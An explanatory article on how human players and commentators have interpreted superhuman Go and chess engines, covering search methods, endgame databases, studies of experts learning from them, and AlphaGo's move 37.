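# How human experts came to understand superhuman Go and chess engines

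## What the engines compute and what it means to understand a move

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. An engine is a program that plays a board game and rates positions and moves, and it is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players in even games. Chess engines reached that level around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go engines followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had expected such a result to take at least another ten years.

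Professionals now study with engines they cannot beat and have adopted many of the engines' moves. But an engine does not explain its moves, so people have had to find their own explanations. Whether they have succeeded depends partly on what the engines compute and partly on what counts as understanding.

### The two games

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. A player captures and removes an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by filling every empty point next to it. The player with more points at the end wins. Under Chinese rules, a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection those stones surround. The surrounded intersections are called territory.

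Surrounding territory takes fewer stones near the edge of the board, because the edge forms part of the boundary. A corner has two edges, a side has one, and the centre has none, so players usually open in the corners, move on to the sides and leave the centre for later. Many corner openings follow a joseki, a worked-out sequence of moves. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, cite a saying among Go players about distance from the edge: the fourth line gives influence, the third gives territory, and the second gives only defeat. Influence is the effect of stones on the empty area around them. A wall, which is a row of stones facing open space, surrounds nothing yet but helps its owner in every later fight nearby, though nobody can measure exactly how much that help is worth.

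Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents draws. If one player is clearly stronger, the weaker one takes Black and has handicap stones on the board before White's first move. In an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse estimated that a two-stone handicap is worth about 18 points.

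Chess players measure an advantage in pawns, the least valuable pieces, because most games are decided by small gains. Course notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) list the classic values: a pawn is 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. A rating of +1.5 for White used to mean that White's position was roughly as good as being a pawn and a half ahead. The unit is no longer tied to the value of a pawn. In 2022 the developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that dominates computer tournaments, redefined +1 as a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. That is a real advantage because draws are common in chess.

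### Search with a hand-written evaluation

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described the plan that chess engines followed for decades. The engine searches by listing the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and so on until it has to stop. The search almost never reaches the end of the game, so the engine scores the last position of each line with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number.

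People wrote the formula that the 2016 version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a sum of terms for material, pawn structure, piece mobility, king safety and much else, each multiplied by a weight that the developers had tuned. The sum means little in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so the engine played out any pending captures and checks before calculating it.

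The engine then uses these numbers to score the moves available in the current position. Suppose White can choose between a quiet move and a greedy one. After the quiet move, Black's replies lead to positions worth +0.4 and +0.6 to White. After the greedy move, they lead to positions worth +3 and −1. The engine has to assume that Black will find the better reply, so it scores the quiet move +0.4 and the greedy one −1, and plays the quiet move. Programmers call this minimax. Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Once the engine has found the reply that brings the greedy move down to −1, it can skip the other replies to that move, because the quiet move is already better.

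In principle, a person can inspect such an engine by following its main line to the end and seeing which terms of the formula made the difference. In practice there are too many lines to follow, since the Stockfish of that time examined about 70 million positions a second.

### Search guided by policy and value networks

This approach was hard to apply to Go. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. Evaluating those positions was also difficult. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) points out that strong players cannot put much of what they know into words. When programmers did write rules down, the rules multiplied and began to contradict one another.

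AlphaGo and its successors learn to evaluate positions instead. They use neural networks, which are in effect formulas with millions of adjustable numbers, and which take the board as input. AlphaGo has two: a policy network that gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and a value network that estimates the result of the game. Later engines such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, use one network for both.

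The search grows a tree one line at a time. Each pass, called a playout or a visit, starts at the current position and runs down through the tree until it comes to a new position. The network rates that position, and the rating enters the running average of every move on the way there. At each fork the engine has to decide which move to follow. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, the public Go engine that he wrote. The playout follows the move *c* for which this sum is largest:

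$$V(c) + 1.1 \times P(c) \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

*V(c)* is the average rating found so far beneath move *c*, on a scale from roughly −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P(c)* is the probability the policy network assigns to *c*, *N* is the total number of playouts so far through all the moves at this fork, and *N(c)* is the number through *c*.

Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. A natural-looking move has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 playouts and an average rating of 0.10. Its sum is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. An odd-looking move has a probability of only 0.05 and 4 playouts, with an average rating of 0.15. Its sum is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26, so the next playout goes there. If the good ratings hold up at greater depth, the odd-looking move accumulates the most playouts, and AlphaZero plays the move with the most playouts in a match. The search can therefore choose a move to which the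 policy network gave a probability of only 0.05.

This search also differs from minimax because it averages evaluations. Under minimax, a single badly wrong evaluation can pass all the way up the search tree and determine the move. Silver and colleagues suggest that such errors tend to cancel out when evaluations are averaged over many positions.

The network learns its ratings from self-play, starting with random numbers. The engine plays against itself, searching at every turn, and stores for each position how the playouts were spread over the moves and who won the game. A training procedure then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the spread of playouts and its value closer to the actual result. A better network makes the search better, and the resulting games train the next network. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, and KataGo played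 4.2 million games of Go. The first AlphaGo began by imitating about 30 million moves by strong human players, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

AlphaZero examined only about 80 thousand chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's number, and concentrated on far fewer lines. Chess engines have since combined the two designs. The Stockfish developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2024, so chess players, like Go players, now work with evaluations from a trained network. Stockfish 18, the 2026 version, can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its developers train its network on evaluations from Lc0, an open engine of the AlphaZero type.

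### Win rate against points

AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded the probability of winning and nothing else. A win by half a point counted for as much as a win by fifty. People count points, because they have no way to work out a reliable win rate during a game; Morse told Lantz that he would use one if he could generate it himself. Usually the two yardsticks favour the same move, but they need not. Here is an invented choice between three moves late in a game of Go:

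| Move | Results in 100 games | Win rate | Average margin | KataGo's combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 wins by 1.5 points, 5 losses by 2.5 | 95% | +1.3 | 0.90 |
| Bold | 80 wins by 21.5 points, 20 losses by 10.5 | 80% | +15.1 | 0.77 |
| Solid | 94 wins by 11.5 points, 6 losses by 2.5 | 94% | +10.7 | 1.02 |

Suppose a safe move wins one more game in a hundred than a bold move, but its average margin is more than nine points smaller. An engine that maximises its win rate plays the safe move, which is why some of AlphaGo's moves looked slack to humans. A player who maximises the average margin plays the bold move and loses four times as often.

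KataGo's rule lands on the solid move. Wu scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and adds a smaller term for the margin:

$$c \times \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here *x* is the final margin in points, *x₀* is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, *b* is the width of the board and *c* sets the weight of points relative to winning. The figures in the table assume *x₀* = 1.5, *b* = 19 and *c* = 0.5. The arctangent flattens far from zero, so ten extra points count for much more near the predicted margin than far above it. Wu included the term partly to make KataGo more useful to people who analyse their games.

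AlphaGo did not try to maximise the number of points it gained, so asking how many points a slack-looking move was meant to gain is a poor way to explain the move.

### Five things that understanding can mean

A modern Go engine gives a player a win rate, sometimes a score estimate in points, and a principal variation, which is the sequence of moves it calculates as best for both sides. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe that the engine cannot explain its moves beyond such estimates. The player has to work out the rest, and "she understands the move" can then mean at least five things, which the following invented example distinguishes.

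Suppose White has a wall of four stones rising from the lower side of the board and facing left. The side is empty from the wall to the left corner, where Black has one stone. It is Black's turn, and the engine recommends a stone in the middle of the lower side, with three empty lines between it and the wall. A player following habit would instead add a second stone to secure the corner. In the principal variation, White presses on the engine's stone from above and Black links it to the corner. Ana, a strong amateur, spends an evening studying the position.

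A Go player shows recognition after the fact when she plays through an engine's variation and agrees that it works, for example because White's wall ends up surrounding no territory. To test for this, a tester can show players a move with its continuation and ask who stands better. A careful tester would also include some inferior moves labeled as the engine's, because players may find merits in any move they believe a superhuman engine chose.

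A week later the same position comes up in a tournament and Ana plays the engine's move. Copying is the easiest kind of understanding to document, if it is understanding at all, because researchers can count how often a move occurs in game records before and after it became known through an engine. But the count doesn't distinguish players who understood the point of the move from those who only remembered it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen already complained in 2020 that players were increasingly mimicking engine moves without properly understanding them.

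Prediction is a harder test. Ana must name the engine's move in positions she has not studied, before seeing it, and do better than similar players who have never worked with an engine. Counting exact matches is a crude measure, because several moves may be almost equally good, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen found that restarting a search can change the engine's recommendation. A fairer measure is how many points a player's moves lose compared with the engine's. Suppose Ana gets ten new positions with a similar wall and an open side, and in eight of them she finds the engine's move or one just as good.

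DeepMind's team estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Dean explains that this number came from the network that had learned to imitate strong human players. It measures how unusual the move was for people, but not how hard it was for them to understand once they had seen it.

Someone asks Ana why the engine's move is good. "You play three lines away from a wall," she replies. Her answer describes the move but doesn't give a reason for it. A reason would be that a wall is worth only as much as the open space in front of it, so Black takes that space away. Knowing the reason matters when the position changes. If Black already has a group on the lower side that White can't capture, the wall no longer has open space in front of it and Black should play elsewhere, but Ana still plays three lines away from the wall.

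The demand that reasons carry over to other positions has a history outside board games. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* recounts that in 1988 Donald Michie reserved the name "ultra-strong" for machine learning that communicates what it has learned in a way that measurably improves people's performance. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations (2020)* reproduces a later measure, by Muggleton and colleagues, of how comprehensible a rule is. People study the rule briefly, and the measure is how accurately they then classify new cases without seeing it.

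Such a test needs a comparison group that learns without help, because an explanation can do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-person games using rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who learned without help, those given the rules played significantly better when the rules fitted what the researchers call a cognitive window, a limit on what people can take in and use, and significantly worse when the rules did not. The games were far simpler than Go, and a Go engine does not give explicit rules, but studying a principal variation twenty moves long could plausibly carry the same risk.

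In Ana's next game the opponent leaves the known sequence. White plays between the black stone and the corner, cutting them apart, instead of pressing from above. The stone has already removed most of the wall's value, so Black can give it up and play a large move elsewhere. Ana tries to rescue it by running towards the centre, and White gains points by chasing her. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the same weakness in players who rely on prepared sequences, saying that a single deviation can leave them unsure what to play next. One can test for it by starting play just after an unexpected but reasonable reply and comparing the points a player loses there with those lost inside the known sequence and in positions for which no sequence exists.

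A player can also understand a move without being able to predict it. A veteran professional might explain the wall perfectly and handle every deviation, yet keep missing the engine's preferred point by one line. A low prediction score would then be poor evidence that the veteran had failed to understand the move.

### The move and the mechanism

These tests check claims about Go on the board, such as the claim that a wall needs open space, without examining the engine's internal computation. Finding out whether anything in the network corresponds to "wall" or "open space" requires measuring the network's internal activity. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think the abstract representations in these networks are unlikely to amount to plans. They still ask Go players to find new narratives for winning plans, whether or not the engines contain them.

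In a thought experiment, they describe OmegaGo, a program that is just a table with a perfect move for each of the roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions. It could never exist, because there isn't enough matter to store the table. The program would only look up the position and return the move, without planning or reasoning. Yet a player could study one of its moves, work out what goes wrong for Black without it, and use the lesson in another game. The player would have found a good reason for the move, even though the program didn't use that reason to choose it.

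Knowing how an engine works does not mean understanding its moves. Dean quotes one of DeepMind's engineers, who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and she largely agrees, since its parts were fairly standard. The rule that steers KataGo's playouts fits on one line. A person can work through it with pencil and paper, as in the example of the odd-looking move, without learning where to play against White's wall.

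## Chess players with perfect endgame tables and strong engines, 1977 to 2016

Chess has a real version of OmegaGo for positions with only a few pieces left on the board. Programmers have computed tables that hold the result of every such position and the number of moves it takes to reach that result. Such a table is called an endgame database, or tablebase, and a program that looks up its moves there never makes a mistake. Chess experts could study perfect play in these positions from the late 1970s, about twenty years before an engine beat the world champion in a match.

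### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first endgame databases, which covered king and queen against king and rook. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) describes the method as Thompson explained it to him.

The program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces, about 1.9 million in all. It marks with a 0 each position in which Black is in checkmate, meaning that White attacks the black king and Black has no way out. Then it takes back one White move from each of these positions, in every way the rules allow, and marks the resulting positions with a 1 because White can give mate in one move.

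When Black is to move, the program assigns a 2 to a position only if every legal move leads to a position it has already marked. If any move leads elsewhere, Black may still escape, so the position stays unmarked for now. The program then assigns a 3 to positions from which White can move to a 2, and continues until it can mark no more positions.

This is minimax run in reverse. Thompson's procedure starts where the result is certain, so it needs no evaluation function at all.

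The computation took half a day on a mainframe. It gave over 1.7 million positions a number, which counts the moves by both sides until mate or the capture of the rook. The highest number was 61, so the longest win takes White 31 moves. The unnumbered positions are draws, apart from a few that Black wins. To play the ending, the program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the lowest number if it has the queen, or the highest if it has the rook.

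Perfect play in this sense can look foolish. Friedel reports that in drawn positions Thompson's programs sometimes gave away their extra material, since the result stayed the same. A human with a queen against a rook would keep the queen and wait for a mistake, but the table doesn't record how hard a position is to play.

### Queen against rook

Players had studied this ending for centuries, and Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book about it in 1895. Grandmasters told Friedel and Thompson that winning it was "quite easy," but then failed to beat the computer when it defended with the rook.

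The best-known player to fail against the database was Walter Browne, an American grandmaster and former US champion. Schaeffer's *(Game-)tree searcher search* dates his attempt to 1977, but *MARK RUBERY CHESS* gives 1978. Browne had the queen, and Thompson's machine Belle defended using the database. The starting position was one of only two that take the full 31 moves to win. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. After 45 moves, he saw that he would not win in time and conceded the draw.

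Browne studied the ending and came back later the same month to play from a different starting position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one available. In *Browne v Belle*, which has notes on both games, a chess.com contributor writing as DavidMMIX says Browne won the second by repeatedly putting Black in zugzwang over the last 16 moves. A player in zugzwang has a position that would hold if it were the other side's turn, but has to move and spoil it.

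One player and two games from different positions are weak evidence, and Browne only just won. But he had learned to recognise the positions in which Black would rather pass, and he could use that again without remembering Belle's moves.

Others learned faster. Peter Leko, a future grandmaster, was 14 when he stayed at Friedel's house and said that of course he could win with the queen. He failed against the computer. That night he worked out the strategy in his head, lying in bed in the dark, and he then won with what Friedel calls flawless play. Friedel also sat the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov down together in front of his Atari after a round of a tournament in Brussels. They had little time and did not win, and they laughed in amazement at the defence.

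In all these trials the players knew the correct verdict beforehand, but until they faced the database they underestimated how long a rook can hold out. They had learned the ending against people, who put the rook on poor squares and lose it quickly.

The English grandmaster John Nunn used the endgame tables to write explanations that players could learn from. In *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* and related work, he described queen against rook as a retreat through a few named set-ups. The defender can hold the rook on the fourth row from the edge, then the third, then the second, and the attacker must force the defender from each set-up to the next. The retreat ends in a position that the French player Philidor published in 1777.

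Chess players name the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8. In Philidor's position, White has the king on c6 and the queen on a5, and Black has the king on b8 and the rook beside it on b7. If it is Black's turn, White wins quickly. For example, if the rook moves to b1, the queen checks on d8, d4, h8 and h7, and the last check also attacks the rook, which White then captures. If it is White's turn, White would like to pass, but the rules forbid it. Instead, the queen checks on e5 and a1 and then returns to a5, while the black king moves into the corner and back, which restores the original position with Black to move.

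The third-row set-up is the hardest to break. In the example Rubery discusses, White needs 19 moves to win and starts by withdrawing the queen from a row close to the black king to f4, nearer the centre. Most players would not think of retreating, but from f4 the queen can answer a rook move along the third row with checks that end in a double attack on king and rook. If the black king comes out to help, checks drive Black into the second-row set-up, from which White can reach Philidor's position.

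A player who knows this can explain the retreat and recognise when it applies. They will not always find the shortest win, but that hardly matters with 19 moves to spare.

More than twenty years after Browne's rematch, grandmasters still failed to win this ending, even though the explanation was in print. In 2001 Peter Svidler, one of the world's leading grandmasters, reached a position against Boris Gelfand that perfect play wins in 13 moves. He could not find the win, and the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko reached the same position with colours reversed, and also drew. The ending is rare in practice, so even professionals may never have learned it properly.

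### Two bishops against a knight

The databases for five-piece endgames began to overturn accepted theory. For more than a century, theorists had believed that two bishops could not generally beat a knight, because the defender could reach a fortress, a set-up the stronger side can't break down. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had described this fortress in 1851. Thompson's database, published in 1983, proved that the bishops win from almost every position.

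John Roycroft, who had suggested the computation, edited *EG*, a magazine about endgames. He was a world-class endgame specialist but, by his own account, not a master-strength player. He had already studied a smaller ending, rook against knight, and won it in a test against a database without an inaccurate move. Donald Michie, a British computer scientist who argued that machine learning should measurably improve people's performance, now wanted to see how far such a specialist could get in an ending that might be too complex for anyone.

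Roycroft began in October 1984. At first he could use twelve lines of play that others had extracted from the database, and any other aid except the database itself. He took one test under those conditions and another after a period of unlimited access, when he could enter any position and receive all the best moves and the length of the win, but no reasons. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that he achieved only partial mastery of the ending.

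His description of a longest win shows where the difficulty lay. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. The black king and knight retreat in good order to the Kling and Horwitz fortress, in about 14 moves.
3. White aims for one of only four positions that drive the black king out for good. This takes about 8 moves.
4. Black struggles to set up the fortress again elsewhere, for more than 20 moves.
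5. White wins the knight in the last 12 or so.

Phase 3 is a usable plan, since a player can memorise four target positions and work towards them. Roycroft had no method that another player could follow for phase 4, which makes up nearly a third of the win. He called it complex and fluid, found nothing like it in any textbook and wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery".

The new verdict itself, that two bishops beat a knight, was easy to learn. *EG* printed it in 1983 but was still publishing detailed accounts of how to win several years later.

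### Thirteen experts and a sheepdog

Michie and Jean Hayes-Michie, a cognitive psychologist, then turned to queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even harder. The database had also shown that this ending, presumed to be a draw, was a win, and the longest win took 71 moves. Roycroft wrote to thirteen chess masters, analysts and endgame specialists, among them Nunn, Pal Benko and Jan Timman. He enclosed one 71-move win and, as a model, his five phases for the bishops and knight ending, and asked them to describe the main features of the play in their own words. They could name phases or patterns, or suggest underlying principles.

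Three replied, all asking to remain anonymous. The first found the play "very hard to understand" and saw no phases in it. He noticed that the queen often jumped far away from the black pieces to control important squares, and he thought the white king did little. The second described the play at length as a series of squeezes, with White repeatedly changing the side from which the queen attacked. He considered the white king's advance essential. The third wrote in just three sentences that White frees the king in 10 moves, squeezes the black pieces from both sides for 33, and then drives them towards a corner for 28. He compared the queen to a sheepdog and the king to the man watching it work.

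These accounts recognisably describe the same game, but they disagree about whether it has stages and whether the king matters. The second expert doubted his own account as he gave it. He wrote that people invent phases to translate the play for others, "but are they really there?" Every manoeuvre he had noticed was already familiar to him. He could not see how a player would know which one to use next, and he suspected that no pattern determined the choice. He added that he might have missed any new manoeuvres because they were new.

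The experiment does not settle whether he was right. The experts saw only one line, which is like judging an engine's idea from a single principal variation, and the second expert said that more examples would have helped him. Ten of the thirteen did not answer. Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed this to awe at the complexity of the problem, though some may have been busy. Nobody tested whether any of the three descriptions helped a player win.

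The second expert did find something useful in the database. Black can draw by reaching one particular fortress, which Italian writers had analysed in the 1760s, but almost everything else loses. He argued that players who know this will at least try to win where they might once have agreed to a draw.

Since the experts had struggled, the researchers wanted a program to find the concepts. One of them, Stephen Muggleton, wrote CIGOL, which builds logical rules from examples and invents new terms when needed. They first tried it on a much easier problem, recognising illegal positions with two kings and a white rook, with White to move.

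A user gave the program CIGOL a position with the white king on c4 and the black king on d5, which is illegal because kings may not be next to each other. The second example had the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL proposed a rule that any position with the kings on those two columns was illegal, and the user rejected it. CIGOL then proposed an unnamed relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent".

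The program had derived a small concept from raw positions, and a person had recognised it. But the concept was a rule about kings that a beginner can learn in a minute. Michie and Hayes-Michie had deliberately started with an easy problem, and in 1988 extracting a teachable plan for queen against two bishops was still an aim.

### Wins that nobody can explain

Larger databases revealed longer wins. Stiller (1996) reported in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* that rook and knight against two knights, a six-piece ending, can take 243 moves to reach either mate or a simpler won ending. The longest six-piece win takes 262 moves when counted to mate, according to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*. In 2005 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a 290-move win in a seven-piece ending, two rooks and a knight against two rooks (*Rook handling*, 2005). Another seven-piece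 ending, queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight, can take 545 moves to mate.

A person can check any of these wins one move at a time, using the database to confirm that the other moves win more slowly or not at all. But nobody has found a plan that would let a player produce such a win, or even tell at move 100 whether White has made progress since move 50. Friedel calls the play of these larger databases completely incomprehensible.

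Nunn's scheme for queen against rook works because the defender passes through a few set-ups that look different and always come in the same order. Roycroft found similar set-ups for most of his ending, but not for the fourth phase. Players have no such set-ups to guide them in the wins that take several hundred moves.

### From Deep Blue to the home computer

Endgame databases cover only the end of a game, so players needed engines to learn about openings and positions with many pieces. Engines were useful well before they were superhuman. In the 1990s grandmasters already used them to check their analysis for blunders, and often found this humbling.

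When Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he was sure that a human player had helped the machine. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, thinks it was wrong to dismiss this suspicion as absurd, whether or not it was true. Engines of that time had a recognisable style. They played best in chaotic positions that demanded exact calculation and were weak in quiet ones that called for a long-term plan. They also valued material highly and changed direction from move to move as opportunities arose. A patient strategic move did not fit this style, so Kasparov suspected that a person was behind it.

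Chess players began to use the phrase "computer move" because of how engines played. It means a move that looks wrong to a strong player but works. It might be a retreat, an ugly pawn move, or a greedy capture that seems to invite an attack. A master rejects such moves within seconds because they resemble others that have failed, while an engine calculates them along with the rest.

When an engine's move surprised a player, the reason was usually the calculation behind it, not an unfamiliar idea of what makes a position good. Professional players had helped write the evaluation functions, and Anicker describes the engines as combining an imperfect version of the chess knowledge people could put into words with enormous calculating power. So a player who followed the engine's line far enough could expect to reach a position that made sense in ordinary chess terms.

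In an invented example, White has a king on g1 and a knight on d4, and wants to start an attack by pushing the pawn from f2 to f4. The engine rates the push −2.8. It recommends moving the king into the corner, to h1, which looks like a wasted turn but which it rates +0.3.

The player makes the push anyway and reads the principal variation. Black replies by attacking the knight with a pawn. The player notices that the black queen on b6 is on the same diagonal as the knight and the white king. The pawn had shielded the king from f2, but now the knight can't move without exposing the king to check, so White loses it. The rating of −2.8 is consistent with this, since a knight is worth about that much. If the king had been in the corner, the knight could have retreated.

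The player can then test the explanation by moving the black queen to another square and running the engine again. If the diagonal was the whole reason, the push should now be playable. If the engine still rates the push poorly, there is another reason to find.

A strong player would see this danger without help. When the point of a move becomes clear only ten moves later, the procedure is the same, but the player has to check many more alternatives. By the 2000s, anyone with a home computer could follow this procedure using an engine stronger than the world champion.

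### What players changed their minds about

The method worked best where positions led to forced play. Anicker finds that the older engines mainly influenced opening preparation and sharp tactical lines, where professionals used them to check whether their ideas were sound. The clearest example is a sacrifice, such as giving up a knight for an attack in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake under pressure. An engine that values material highly takes the knight and searches for a defence. If it finds one, the player knows before the game that the attack is a bluff; otherwise, the player can use the sacrifice even if it looks reckless.

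Beliefs about defence changed for the same reason. An engine searches for the best defence even in miserable-looking positions where people give up. Browne and the other grandmasters had first seen such defence in the endgame of queen against rook, where the side with the rook survived far longer than they thought possible. Engines on home computers let players see it in any position they set up.

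Long-term plans were different because nothing is forced in a quiet position, and the principal variation may end with the pieces rearranged and the evaluation barely changed. That evaluation depends on the hand-written formula, which was often less accurate than a grandmaster's judgment. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which a human and an engine play as a team, with the human supplying the strategy and the engine checking the tactics.

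Human judgement kept this role for a surprisingly long time. During the 2024 world championship, a former challenger for the title recalled that ten years earlier he would have faced a supercomputer without fear, with only an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge. By 2024 he was no longer sure that he would add anything. By his account, the change came after 2014, at least 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. Anicker connects it with the neural engines that followed AlphaZero, which no longer relied on human descriptions of a good position.

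### Authority without understanding

Anicker studied the change through how people talk about chess. He collected about 271 hours of transcribed commentary, some 2.2 million words, from eleven world championships and qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024. He searched it for words such as "engine", "computer" and "human" and read the passages that contained them.

In 2013 the official commentators worked without an engine to offer a human view, but viewers running one at home knew more than the commentators did. The 2014 championship introduced a compromise that became standard. A bar beside the board shows how strongly the engine favours one side, but the engine's recommended moves stay hidden, so the commentators have to work out why the bar moves.

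Explaining the evaluation bar during a live game is the same exercise as finding the reason for a computer move, but without the principal variation. Anicker observes that commentators usually base their assessment on the bar and retract it at once if the two conflict. They can probably find a good reason for any evaluation the engine gives, and the audience cannot tell whether they would have reached the same view unaided.

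Commentators have kept a separate standard for human play. Anicker found 24 cases in which they called a move good "practically speaking" and 5 in which they called it good "from a human point of view". Such a move may not be the engine's choice, but it gives the opponent hard problems to solve at the board. Anicker takes this language as evidence that players have surrendered all authority over which moves are objectively good. It could also be a sign of understanding, because a commentator has to know how people think to say which engine moves they will miss.

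Openings give him stronger evidence that players now know more than they understand. Professionals memorise long sequences from their engines and try to surprise opponents with them. One French grandmaster faced a prepared piece sacrifice on move 18 of his favourite opening. But players often do not understand what they have memorised, and they make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves the prepared line. A commentator on the 2024 championship explained, "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you". Ana failed in the same way, because she knew the engine's move but not what to do when White answered it differently.

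Most of these complaints date from the period of neural engines, so the problem may have been less severe before 2016 than they suggest. Anicker studied what commentators said and did not test players, so he can't say how often players who memorise a line also know the reasons for it.

Some grandmasters have adapted by choosing an early move that engines rate as slightly inferior, to reach a position the opponent has not memorised, so that both sides have to think for themselves. Anicker uses this to explain a finding by Bilalić and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that elite players had become a little less precise in recent years, measured against engines. If he is right, the drop is partly deliberate.

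## AlphaGo's games, 2015 to 2017: how long each surprise lasted

Go professionals had much less time than chess players to get used to a stronger opponent. Until 2015 the best Go programs played no better than strong amateurs, and professionals had little reason to study their moves. AlphaGo then went from beating the European champion to beating the world's top-ranked player in nineteen months. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not set up a position and see how the program evaluated it, as chess players did at home. They had to work from AlphaGo's games and whatever DeepMind published about them.

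### Five losses behind closed doors

Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (professional ranks run from 1 dan up to 9 dan), played AlphaGo in October 2015 and lost all five official games. He won two of five quick informal games, according to course notes from the University of Alberta. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced it in *AlphaGo*.

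Fan said that if nobody had told him AlphaGo was a computer, he might have taken it for a real person, a little strange but very strong. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, could not tell from the game records which player was the computer. He noticed only that AlphaGo managed its time differently and played calmly where a human might have started a fight (*Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Scientific American).

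Professionals took AlphaGo's calm play for weakness. According to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*, an essay written just after AlphaGo's last match in May 2017, they criticised its soft moves and could not see how DeepMind dared to challenge Lee Sedol. They may well have judged the five games correctly. When the two versions played each other, the one that met Lee in March 2016 was more than three handicap stones stronger than the one that had played Fan. The professionals did not foresee that a program could improve so much in five months.

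Fan went on to work with DeepMind. In September 2016 the company published his commentaries on all five of Lee's games and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself. Two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, analyzed the games with him, as Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*. The live commentators in March could see only the board, but Fan also had AlphaGo's win rates and some of its predicted continuations.

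### Move 37

Lee lost the first game on 9 March 2016 and played the second the next day as White. Go players letter the columns A to T, leaving out I, and number the rows. Lee had a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo's 37th move was P10, diagonally next to that stone on the fifth line.

Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory underneath while the attacker gains influence over the centre. The further from the edge the attacker plays, the more territory the opponent gets. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent advance along the fourth, which usually gives away too much. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind explains that Go players therefore learn from childhood to play the move only on the third or fourth line.

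Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lucas Baker was narrating the game for his colleagues at DeepMind's London office. He paused, then tried to work out the reason for the move aloud, and everyone in the room spent the next hour or two debating what AlphaGo's plan might be. According to a second-hand report from a user in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at the move and rated it as the work of a 4- or 5-dan.

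Another user in the thread found the move less alien, pointing out that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, had played a fifth-line shoulder hit when he was building a huge centre, on the 5-5 point against a stone on the 4-4 point. This is compatible with DeepMind's estimate that a human would play move 37 once in 10,000 times, since a very rare move can still use an idea someone has had before.

A partial explanation appeared within a day. AlphaGo's 15th move was a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart. Professionals usually save this peep for much later and never play it without first extending along the bottom. Kierulf (2016) observed in *AlphaGo Don't Care* on 10 March that AlphaGo made the early peep work by adding a stone at move 29 and then playing the shoulder hit. Black ended up with ten points of territory there.

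Lee, playing White, never got the large strip of territory that a fifth-line shoulder hit is usually thought to give away. He could have pushed along the fourth line at Q10. As *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* recounts, he felt he had to defend towards the top at P11 instead, and late in the game AlphaGo forced his boundary back to the second line. This result depended partly on Lee's choices, and the rule against the move may still be right in most positions.

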